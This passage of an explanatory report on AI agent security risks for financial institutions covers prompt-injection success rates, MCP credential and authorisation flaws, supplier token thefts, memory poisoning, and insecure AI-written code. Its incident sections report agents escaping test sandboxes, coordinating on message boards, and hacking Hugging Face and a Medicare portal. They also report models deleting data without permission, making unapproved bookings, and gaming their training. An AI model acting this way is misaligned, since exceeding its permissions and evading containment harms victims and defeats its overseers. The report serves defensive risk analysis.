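In practice, attempts are not independent. Opus 4.5's single-attempt success rate of 4.7% would imply a 38% chance of at least one success within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average would still be 4.7%, but no number of attempts would raise the overall success rate above 50%. When scenarios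 differ in this way, the formula overstates the risk, and the error grows with n.

Attempts are also not independent in other ways, and these favour the attacker. He learns from his failures, so his tenth attempt may be better than his first, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues depended on this. He may be able to practise on the same commercial model in his own account, where the insurer cannot see him. Once he has a text that works, he can put it in a hundred invoices, and those attempts will tend to succeed together. The same text may also work against two insurers that use the same model and similar harnesses.

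The insurer can also lower the attacker's odds by limiting n. If it suspends a customer's access after the first detected attack, the relevant figure is the chance of success in one or two attempts, provided that the insurer detects failed attacks and the attacker cannot easily open another account.

### Whether the flaw can be eliminated

In joint guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) noted that agents inherit the weaknesses of the LLMs inside them, including prompt injection. In September it said that prompt injection cannot be fixed and urged organisations to put controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. It released guidance on harnesses at about the same time. David C had said only that developers might never eliminate the flaw. OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem because it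 sells agents, conceded much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5.

The argument for this view is that a model has only a learned tendency to keep instructions and data apart, which doesn't guarantee that it will. The record supports this argument, since defences have repeatedly looked sound until someone attacked them properly. But neither the argument nor the record establishes a minimum success rate for attacks. Nobody has ruled out that developers could reduce success to one attempt in a million, or that a future model could keep instructions and data separate.

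Anthropic reports that attack success rates are falling. The best comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which were tested on the same benchmark. Attackers succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5. The larger drop, from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5, is harder to interpret because the benchmark changed. Better training could plausibly explain a real improvement. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, but training against attacks that researchers kept improving during the training gave real protection, at least against attacks of the same kind. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar training, with simulated attackers, as a promising way to strengthen agents.

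Even so, as Nasr and colleagues stress, a test in which every attack fails does not prove that nobody will break the model. The developer also usually chooses the attackers and decides when they stop. Anthropic's case would be much stronger if outsiders with large budgets and full knowledge of the safeguards had tried for months to hijack Opus 5 and failed.

On present evidence, ASD is right that an institution cannot buy a model without the flaw. Anthropic's figures show that it can buy one in which attacks succeed far less often, but how much this helps depends on what the agent can do. At a 0.2% success rate, each attempt to get a $2,000 payment from the claims agent would earn a fraudster $4 on average, which may not be worth the effort of making the claim. If a bank let an agent with the same model release $5 million transfers, each attempt would earn $10,000 on average.

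## Insecure integrations: tools, connectors and credentials

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials, or takes over the software that holds them, may not need to deceive the model at all.

### How an agent connects to other systems

The claims agent needs access to a policy database, an email service and a payment system. Its developers could connect it to the payment system with an API key, a long secret string that the harness sends with each request. The payment system checks that the key is valid and carries out the request, so a thief who copies the key can send requests as if they came from the insurer's harness. Many keys work until someone cancels them.

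A delegated access token gives a program limited access to an account without the account holder's password. Many services issue such tokens under a standard called OAuth. Suppose the insurer keeps its customer records in Salesforce, an online service. An administrator logs in to Salesforce, reads the permissions the agent's software needs, and approves them. Salesforce then issues an access token, and often a refresh token that the software can exchange for new access tokens without involving the administrator again. The administrator can let the software read records but not change them. A thief who copies the token gets the same access, and Salesforce will not ask for a password or phone code because the administrator has already supplied them.

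Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for such connections, so that developers need not write a new connection for every pairing of model and system. The insurer or a supplier runs an MCP server, a program that sits between the agent and, for example, the policy database. The server sends the harness a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the input values it needs. The harness adds this list to the context. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the harness passes the request to the server, which queries the database with its own credentials and returns the result.

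The insurer relies on the server's author to write code that matches its description, and on the server's operator to keep the credentials safe. The model selects a tool based on little more than the tool's description. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database receives only the server's identity, not that of the agent or person behind a request. The database's owner therefore depends on the server to refuse unauthorized requests.

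The first version of MCP did not require servers to check who was calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way of connecting programs on one computer. A March 2025 revision made OAuth the standard method for servers reached over the internet, but authentication is still optional and many operators leave it out.

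### Excessive permissions and the confused deputy

Developers often give an agent more access than its task needs, because a missing permission causes an error immediately, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until an attack. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's.

Their procurement scenario, mentioned earlier, shows how such access builds up. The company wants its purchasing agent to work without interruptions, so it reviews the agent's broad permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to accept the purchasing agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool and uses it to send the purchasing agent carefully worded requests. The agent, now a confused deputy, makes contract changes and payments that an ordinary user could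 not make.

The audit log looks legitimate because every entry in it is accurate. As with the claims agent's payment, the system records which account made the change but not who prompted it, because it never received that information. Software that detects unusual behaviour also has little evidence to use, because the requests come from the usual machine under the usual account, whereas an intruder with a stolen employee password might log in at an odd hour or from a foreign country. To find the cause, an investigator would need the agent's record of what it had read before each request, if the company kept one.

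Some MCP servers make the log even less informative by forwarding the caller's token to another system, which then records the server's actions under the token owner's name (Kraishan, 2026, *Same Name, Different Server*). Kraishan estimates that about one in 200 public servers contains code that does this.

Customers' own agents pose a related problem for banks. If a customer gives an agent her password, the bank's log records the agent's logins as hers. By October 2026, large American banks had found such agents and were restricting them, according to *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) and *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026).

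### Shared and long-lived tokens

An attacker who copies a token can do whatever it permits until it expires or someone revokes it. A one-hour expiry forces the attacker to work fast or steal another token, but if the token never expires, the attacker can wait for months, and the institution may not know that it has anything to revoke.

When several agents share a token, no one can tell from the log which agent made a request, and revoking the token stops them all. If an insurer runs its claims, email and payment agents on one token and suspects it has been stolen, it must either leave a possible thief with access or halt the work of all three agents.

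Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of the live MCP servers they identified relied on API keys or static tokens, which stay the same until someone replaces them. These credentials are a reasonable choice for a single user who guards the key well, so the figure measures how common they are, not how many are at risk.

### Authorisation checked once and then cached

Checking permissions for every request takes time, so developers often have a program check once and store (cache) the answer for reuse. The program can then keep using that answer after a change has made it wrong.

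In a second scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent keeps using the permissions it stored at start-up, so the attacker can use it to call sensitive account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the billing and refund agents, and can take data and manipulate payments.

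MCP servers are prone to this mistake because the protocol gives them no reliable way to identify who is behind each request. Huang and colleagues found that some servers perform no check, many check once and then accept requests from any caller, and a smaller number check again when a new caller appears. If a server checks only once, an employee who logs in in the morning may open it to every other program that can reach it for the rest of the day.

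The researchers built a tool that traces the path from a request to a sensitive operation, looks for a permission check on the way, and tests some servers while they run. It classed 46.4% of 6,137 servers as having missing, cached or reused authorisation. This figure combines servers that check once with servers that never check, and a cached permission matters much less on a server that only one person's computer can reach. In a separate preliminary study of 87 popular open-source projects, the researchers found eight (about 9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That percentage is probably closer to the share of servers that an outsider could seriously abuse.

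### Malicious and altered tool descriptions

A tool's description enters the model's context, so whoever writes it can try to steer the model. In an attack known as tool poisoning, the developer of a currency converter might use its description to instruct the model to include the customer's account details in every request. The employee sees a correct conversion, while the developer receives the account details. Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the harness loads the malicious text before the agent opens any documents.

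A tool's description can also do harm without containing hidden instructions. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one's.

Kraishan looked for tool poisoning in the official public registry of MCP servers as it stood in August 2026. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of the 21,643 listed servers, and an automated scan for known signs of poisoning found none. This result is reassuring about crude attacks, but the scanner would miss disguised instructions and recovered tool descriptions from only about a third of the code repositories. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The two studies used different scanners on different servers, so the true rate remains uncertain.

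Kraishan found much more evidence of change. A server can behave well while an institution reviews it and turn hostile afterwards, which security researchers call a rug pull. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifier, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The typical server that changed did so on the day it was first published. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine. But the registry keeps no record of tool descriptions, so an institution has to keep its own copy to check whether a server's tools have changed since it approved them.

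### A compromised supplier: Salesloft Drift

An institution can also lose data when a supplier fails to protect the tokens the supplier holds. The largest known case involved Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift read and write those companies' records in Salesforce and other systems.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the findings of an investigation by the security company Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code. They downloaded material and explored the company's systems, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. When CyberScoop reported on the findings, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either system or why it had kept the tokens in Drift's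 environment.

From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from one company's Salesforce account after another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the attackers took customer and user records and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys that might give access to other systems. Salesforce's own software was not at fault, and the attackers did not need to manipulate the chatbot's model.

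Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google disclosed the theft on 26 August and two days later warned that every token connected to Drift might be compromised, including those for email.

A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted" by the Drift breach. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, says without that qualification that the breach affected more than 700. Google's weaker wording is safer because Google was closer to the evidence.

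The attack reached suppliers of financial institutions. FINRA knew of several affected vendors that its member firms used, and it notified those firms. Fenergo, which sells software to financial institutions, confirmed that the attackers had accessed part of its corporate Salesforce data but said that its customers' platforms were untouched. It is less clear whether the attackers took data directly from any bank or insurer. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an unofficial tally, lists 31 victims, mostly technology and security companies. None is a bank or insurer, but this is weak evidence because hundreds of possible victims remain unnamed. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment firm, disclosed a breach at about the same time but said it was unrelated to Salesforce, according to BetaKit's *SINs among customer data accessed in Wealthsimple security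 breach*.

### Exposed MCP servers

While sampling MCP servers that required no authentication, Zhou and colleagues found one connected to a company's customer database. The company had meant the server for internal use but had put it on the internet. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The flaw is now catalogued as CVE-2025-61510. The researchers reported it to the company, which they do not name, and they do not say whether anyone else had found the records first.

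A login does not always help. Many MCP servers let any program register itself and nominate the web address to which the server should send its login codes. On a server that software developers used to monitor errors, an attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker registers a program and nominates an address he controls.
2. He sends the victim a link to the server's genuine login page.
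3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The server sends a login code to the attacker's address, and he exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 servers with OAuth. All of them had at least one flaw, and 114 accepted any address. The sample was not random, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers that had strict corporate access controls. Those servers are the most like the ones a bank would run.

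Four studies from 2026 give some idea of how common weaknesses are:

| Study | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers found through two internet scanning services | 40.6% offered tools without authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live servers found through 11 public sources in July | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorisation |
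| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry with available code | About 7.6% had a serious weakness |

The highest figure, from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), is the easiest to misread because it counts servers without OAuth, some of which may have used an API key instead. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but only 40.6% had no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. Many public servers are also short-lived. Of those Padilla found in one search, 41.6% were gone three days later.

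Kraishan's figure is the lowest partly because Kraishan reduced the estimates after a manual check found that only 56% of the scanner's warnings were real. A server's popularity on GitHub was almost useless for predicting its safety.

Confirmed flaws are far fewer. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) searched the public catalogue of software flaws and had validated only 24 in MCP software by February 2026, though it rated most of them high or critical. Researchers had been studying the protocol for little more than a year, so the low count reflects limited scrutiny more than it reflects safety.

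None of these studies sampled the private servers inside banks and insurers, so the share of those that are insecure is unknown. The figures for public servers are most relevant to an institution whose staff can install a public server themselves. A written policy against unapproved AI tools would not by itself stop staff from installing one.

### One connector, many institutions

Similar thefts followed the theft of Drift's tokens. On 12 June 2026, Klue, a supplier of software for tracking business competitors, detected an intrusion. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, the attackers entered Klue's systems with the credentials of a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person. They took customers' OAuth tokens, used them to copy records from Salesforce in bulk, and sent extortion emails to the victims. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected,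 including Insurity, which supplies software to insurers. FINRA does not mention an AI agent, but a supplier that connects an agent to Salesforce holds the same kind of token.

The security companies HackerOne, BeyondTrust and Tanium were victims of both the Drift and Klue thefts. Replacing the tokens for one connector does not protect the others, so a company's exposure grows with every supplier it gives access to.

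A shared supplier can also cause many firms to lose data at once. Suppose 50 insurers each run their own connector, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. On average, one insurer a year loses data, and the chance that all 50 do so in the same year is negligible. If all 50 instead use one supplier's connector, with a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them, the average is still one insurer a year, but the losses all come together, in 2% of years. The insurers would then compete for the same investigators while criminals used the stolen records to defraud customers across the whole industry.

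The 2% would probably change too. An attacker would put more effort into breaching a supplier that holds 50 insurers' tokens than into breaching any one of those insurers, although the supplier may also defend itself better than a small insurer could. Concentration also speeds up the response to a breach. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke Drift's tokens for everyone in one day, which would have taken far longer if hundreds of companies had needed to find and cancel their own.

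Risk may also be concentrated in the companies that host MCP servers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found a strong correlation between the platform that hosted a server and how well the server authenticated callers. If the platforms' default settings are the reason, a poor default could expose many unrelated institutions. However, the study measured servers only once, in June 2025, and could not establish the cause.

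Some institutions depend on connectors that only their vendors use. Between 23 October and 19 November 2025, attackers reached Salesforce customers' data through Gainsight, a customer-management product, and a criminal group claimed to have accessed the data of hundreds of organisations. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* on the breach warned firms that they might be exposed through a vendor that used Gainsight, even if they did not use it themselves. FINRA could contact some of these firms because they had disclosed the link in a questionnaire about their suppliers. A bank that records only its direct suppliers would not have seen from those records that the breach might affect it.

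## Manipulation and misuse of autonomous agents

A chatbot that follows an injected instruction gives one bad answer, which the person reading it may notice. An agent can act on the instruction over many steps, save it for later tasks and pass it to other agents before an employee checks its work. An attacker can therefore gain more from one successful injection against an agent, and the institution will find it harder to trace the cause. Harm can also occur without injection, when an employee asks an agent for something improper or an agent exceeds its limits on its own.

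### Memory poisoning

Developers can give an agent memory across tasks by having the harness save notes and add the relevant ones to the context of later tasks. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the harness to save a false note. For example, the agent might read a malicious document in March, save a line from it, and act on that line in June.

The delay helps the attacker. By June the note is among the institution's own records, and unless the harness saved its origin, nothing shows that an outsider wrote it. An investigator who checks what arrived on the day of the bad decision will find nothing hostile. The note also keeps working until someone deletes it, even if the institution has since blocked whoever wrote the document.

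Microsoft (2026) found that ordinary companies were already trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory as a form of marketing. Over 60 days, its researchers examined web addresses in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts designed to do this. The prompts came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance. One of the companies sold security products.

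The companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. A financial blog used its button to ask the assistant to remember the blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance. The request appears where the user normally types, so a model trained to disregard instructions in documents has no cue that an outsider wrote it.

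Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an assistant's later answers. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own Copilot. Its example of serious harm is a hypothetical finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after a poisoned assistant recommends the supplier. Microsoft also sells software that can detect such links. Even so, its examples leave little doubt that companies are trying to influence assistants this way, and free tools let any website owner add such a button.

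### A builder's quote

Suppose the insurer with the claims agent introduces another agent to choose builders for larger home repairs. This agent reads quotes, keeps notes on builders from job to job, and books the work. For one job, three builders quote $8,200, $9,000, and $10,700. The most expensive builder adds a paragraph to his quote, in the style of the insurer's procurement staff, saying that the insurer has made him its first choice for water damage and that the agent should record this.

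If the model follows the paragraph for that job only, the insurer pays $2,500 more than the lowest quote. If the agent also saves the note, it may choose him for the next 40 water damage jobs, which would cost the insurer $100,000 at the same margin. Anthropic measured a 0.2% success rate for single attempts against Opus 5. At that rate, a doctored quote would cost the insurer $5 on average if it could affect one job, and $200 if it could affect 40. Anthropic's test was not designed around this attack, so the real rate could be higher or lower, but memory multiplies the expected loss by 40 whatever the rate.

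The builder is a genuine supplier whose quotes the agent has to read. He could also write something milder, such as that insurers across the state prefer him for water damage, and a filter could hardly block ordinary advertising like this. The insurer could use ordinary code to flag every job that does not go to the cheapest builder, but quotes differ in scope and quality, which is presumably why the insurer wanted a model to compare them.

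Blue41's test of a European bank's assistant resembles this example, but the planted text made the assistant deceive a customer and did not affect a purchase or payment.

### How bad instructions spread between agents

Developers often divide a job among several agents. The insurer might have one agent read documents, another decide claims and a third make payments. If the reading agent summarises the plumber's doctored invoice as "repair approved by an assessor as an exception", the deciding agent receives only that summary. The summary comes from one of the insurer's own agents and doesn't show the white text that produced it.

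A false statement can spread in the same way without an attacker. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical system in which a small flaw makes agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until they overload the system. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to the rest. Each agent logs only its own part of the work, so an investigator may struggle to tell which one caused the error.

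A second agent that checks the first gives less protection than it appears to. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists shared blind spots as a failure to expect when an organisation runs several agents together. An attack that fools each agent once in 500 attempts would fool both about once in 250,000 if their errors were independent, but about once in 500 if both agents use the same model and fail on the same texts.

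An attacker can also impersonate a trusted agent. Suppose an insurer's payment agent releases money when it reads a message that the fraud-checking agent has cleared a claim. If the message is only text in the context, anyone who can get text into that context can forge it. The insurer can prevent this by having the harness verify a cryptographic signature on each message, so that a forger would need the fraud-checking agent's secret key. But a signature only proves which agent sent the message, and it remains valid even if an injected instruction caused that agent to send it.

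There is little public evidence of such attacks on financial institutions. The theft through Grok and Bankrbot involved two agents, but the OECD's summary does not explain how the instruction passed between them.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

An insurer can switch off all its own agents, but it cannot switch off a broker's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Australian Government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, sort systems of agents by how much common governance their owners can count on:

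| Governance | Who runs the agents | Example from insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation runs them all | An insurer's internal claims pipeline |
| Federated | Several organisations, under agreed rules | A platform where insurers' and brokers' agents exchange quotes |
| Open | Anyone, with no central authority | A customer's personal agent lodges a claim with the insurer's agent |

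Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation loses control at each step down this table. On the shared platform, the insurer can change its own agent and leave the platform, but it needs the other members' agreement to change the rules, and their interests may differ from its own. In the open setting, the insurer depends on public infrastructure that it does not control. They conclude that, for some risks, no existing organisation is in a position to act.

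The study provides an analytical framework and does not measure how often these failures occur. It is useful for deciding whether to connect an agent at all. For example, thorough testing of an insurer's claims agent against the insurer's own systems does not show how it will behave with a broker's agent, which the broker can change without notice.

### Insiders

Employees can misuse an agent without hiding any text or stealing any credentials. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates on a company's computers. The company lets it write to files almost anywhere because updates can affect any part of a system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply the latest patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. These logs record traffic in and out of the network, so the insider may have erased evidence of other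 activity.

The insider could not have deleted the logs himself. He succeeded because the system checked the agent's permissions but not his. This is another confused deputy problem, and the same design would let a call-centre employee who can open only her own customers' accounts use an agent with wider access to look up a celebrity's mortgage.

Before AI agents, the insider would have needed an administrator's password or the help of an administrator, who might have asked why the logs needed cleaning. A model may also refuse the request, but the employee can keep rewording it. This scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies do not report how often employees attempt it. The motive is familiar to banks, which have long dealt with staff who look up records they should not see.

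### Harm without an attacker

In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had asked for a booking, and nobody had tried to manipulate the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of the unintended behaviour it had warned about in May.

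Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In an example from the May guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, an insurer's agent told to reduce the backlog of open claims could close claims it had not assessed.

Agents can also do damage that serves no purpose. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and entire databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). This source is an AI-generated summary of press reports and does not include how often the deletions happened or what the developers had asked the model to do.

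An institution that plans only for attackers will be poorly prepared for incidents that involve no hostile instructions, because filtering incoming text for such instructions won't help. A limit on what the agent can delete works whether the cause is an attacker, an employee or the model's own error.

### Models that left their test environments

The most serious incidents without an attacker happened at AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit software to obtain a secret code. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. However, they could install software through an internal package server that was connected to the internet.

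OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents then exploited flaws in the package server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. One agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face is a platform where researchers share AI models. Agents then combined several flaws to run code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data while looking for the answers to their exercises.

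OpenAI identified several causes. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and agents rarely gave up on exercises that seemed impossible. The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This is evidence that agents can influence each other, though OpenAI had not set out to measure how often it happens.

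One OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on the same server in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the server rebuilt, and the agents found new ways out within days.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to TechSpot, the company found these incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. That partly excuses the models, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth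 case.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access. CNN reported intrusions during tests by Meta, and The Indian Express reported intrusions during tests by Google.

### The Medicare portal

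The case closest to an ordinary business task involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the Australian Government's announcement in September 2026 that the agent had hacked a portal for Medicare statistics in June and accessed public and non-public files.

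Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the site and found that its code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. He suggested that the files the agent had supposedly written to the server might only have been charts the portal generated on request.

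Documents tabled in parliament in November weaken these doubts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In it, OpenAI said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. Services Australia then confirmed that the vulnerability existed. Guest access may explain why the agent needed no password, but it would not normally let visitors to a statistics site read its program files. "Hack" therefore seems a fair description, although the details of the agent's actions come from OpenAI. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

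The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Martin also reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found agents it linked to OpenAI using SQL injection and similar techniques against that institute and two American sites. The agents were doing routine data retrieval at the time. An agent could use the same techniques against a bank's public website when its user only wanted to compare mortgage rates.

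Victims may also learn of an incident late. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but emailed Services Australia on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the access. The email went unnoticed for about a day and a half in an inbox for public tips. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting. US law is unlikely to require such reporting soon. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such incidents at OpenAI.

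### What the incidents imply for an institution's own agents

A bank cannot use these cases to estimate the risk from an agent it buys. The developers had turned off safeguards that their commercial products include, a point the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed about the Hugging Face case in July. Some of the models were research prototypes, and most of the known tasks were hacking exercises. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but one can infer little from that figure about how the models behave without knowing how many of the runs had a route to the internet.

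The Medicare case is more relevant because the task was ordinary research, though that agent also lacked the usual safeguards. It suggests that an agent may try other means when permitted ones fail, so a bank should not assume it will stop when refused. OpenAI's finding about unsolved exercises also supports this. An agent needs a permitted way to report that it cannot finish a task.

The claims agent could not have done any of this, whatever its model wrote, because its harness runs only four functions, none of which executes code. The agents in these incidents had far more freedom. Their closest equivalent in most banks is a coding agent that can run commands. For such an agent, the bank has to examine the sandbox and every internal service it can reach, since OpenAI's agents escaped theirs through a package server.

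## Vulnerabilities in code written by AI

A coding agent confined to a sandbox can still harm a bank, because the bank runs the code the agent writes. A flaw in that code can give an outsider access to customer records long after the agent has finished its task.

### Two readings of "exploit injection"

APRA listed exploit injection among its five attack pathways but did not define it. An exploit is input or code that takes advantage of a software flaw. APRA may have meant that AI tools write code with exploitable flaws, which institutions deploy and attackers later find. Or it may have meant that an institution's systems run a model's output without checking it, so an attacker who can influence the output can run commands on them.

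In Positive Security's test of its own bank, the bank's web page ran part of the assistant's answer as code, which is an example of unchecked output. Something similar could happen at an insurer that lets staff question its claims database in plain English. The model turns each question into a database command, and the harness runs it. If text in a claimant's letter has steered the model, the command may delete records. Parameterised queries do not help, because the model writes the whole command, not just a value within it. The insurer has to restrict the database account, for example by making it read-only.

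The word "injection" fits unchecked output better, since a flaw that a model writes by mistake isn't injected. But APRA also told institutions to test AI-generated code, software components and libraries for security, so it was worried about generated flaws too. Institutions have to guard against both, whichever APRA meant. They also have to guard against attackers who plant malicious code by publishing packages under names that models invent or by hijacking coding tools.

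### Flaws that recur

Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to build the payee search box from the earlier example of SQL injection. The agent could write the database query in either of these ways:

```python
# Unsafe: joins the customer's text to the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM payees WHERE name = '" + text + "'")

# Corrected: sends the customer's text separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM payees WHERE name = ?", (text,))
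```

The safe and unsafe versions of the code both find "Smith", so both pass a test that searches for that name. A search for "O'Brien" breaks the unsafe version because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name. Attackers exploit the same flaw in SQL injection.

Coding agents still write potentially unsafe code, even when working on security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns, on 675 security-related pull requests (code changes proposed for review) by AI agents. Semgrep reported 853 findings, which are suspicious patterns rather than proven flaws. The most common was a text-matching rule so inefficient that a carefully chosen input could stall the program. Many others were database queries and operating system commands built by joining strings.

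If the table holds every customer's payees, the corrected query above still lets one customer see another's, because it does not restrict the search to the logged-in customer. Missing authorisation checks like this appear repeatedly in Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. In the program MyTube, for instance, a stranger could register a passkey, which replaces a password, and become an administrator.

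The tracker also includes unsafe defaults. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, had a chat plugin with a list of users allowed to give the agent orders. If the owner turned the list on but left it empty, the plugin accepted orders from anyone who could message it, when it should have accepted them from nobody.

Hard-coded secrets are passwords or API keys written directly into a program, where anyone who can read the code can copy them. People and models both hard-code secrets, presumably because the program then works immediately.

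These flaws probably share some causes. Models learn from public code, which contains many examples of each flaw. People who request a feature describe what it should do but seldom what it should not allow. A programmer who tests only normal use will see the feature work and may miss the flaw.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to write the function that Django, a popular framework for building websites, uses to check a password against its stored, scrambled form. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does an extra calculation so that the reply takes as long as usual. The agent's version replied immediately. It gave the right answer every time, but an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. On a bank's login page, this would give the attacker a list of customers to target.

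### Benchmarks that score function and security separately

The early studies that people still cite tested tools that suggested a few lines of code at a time. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues found roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios to be vulnerable. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes a study by Perry and colleagues, in which people who used an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. Both results are out of date because agents now write whole features and can run and revise their own code.

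Newer benchmarks test whether code works and then whether it withstands attack. *BAXBENCH* (2025) has models build the server side of 28 applications in various programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Testers then run attacks written by experts against the finished applications.

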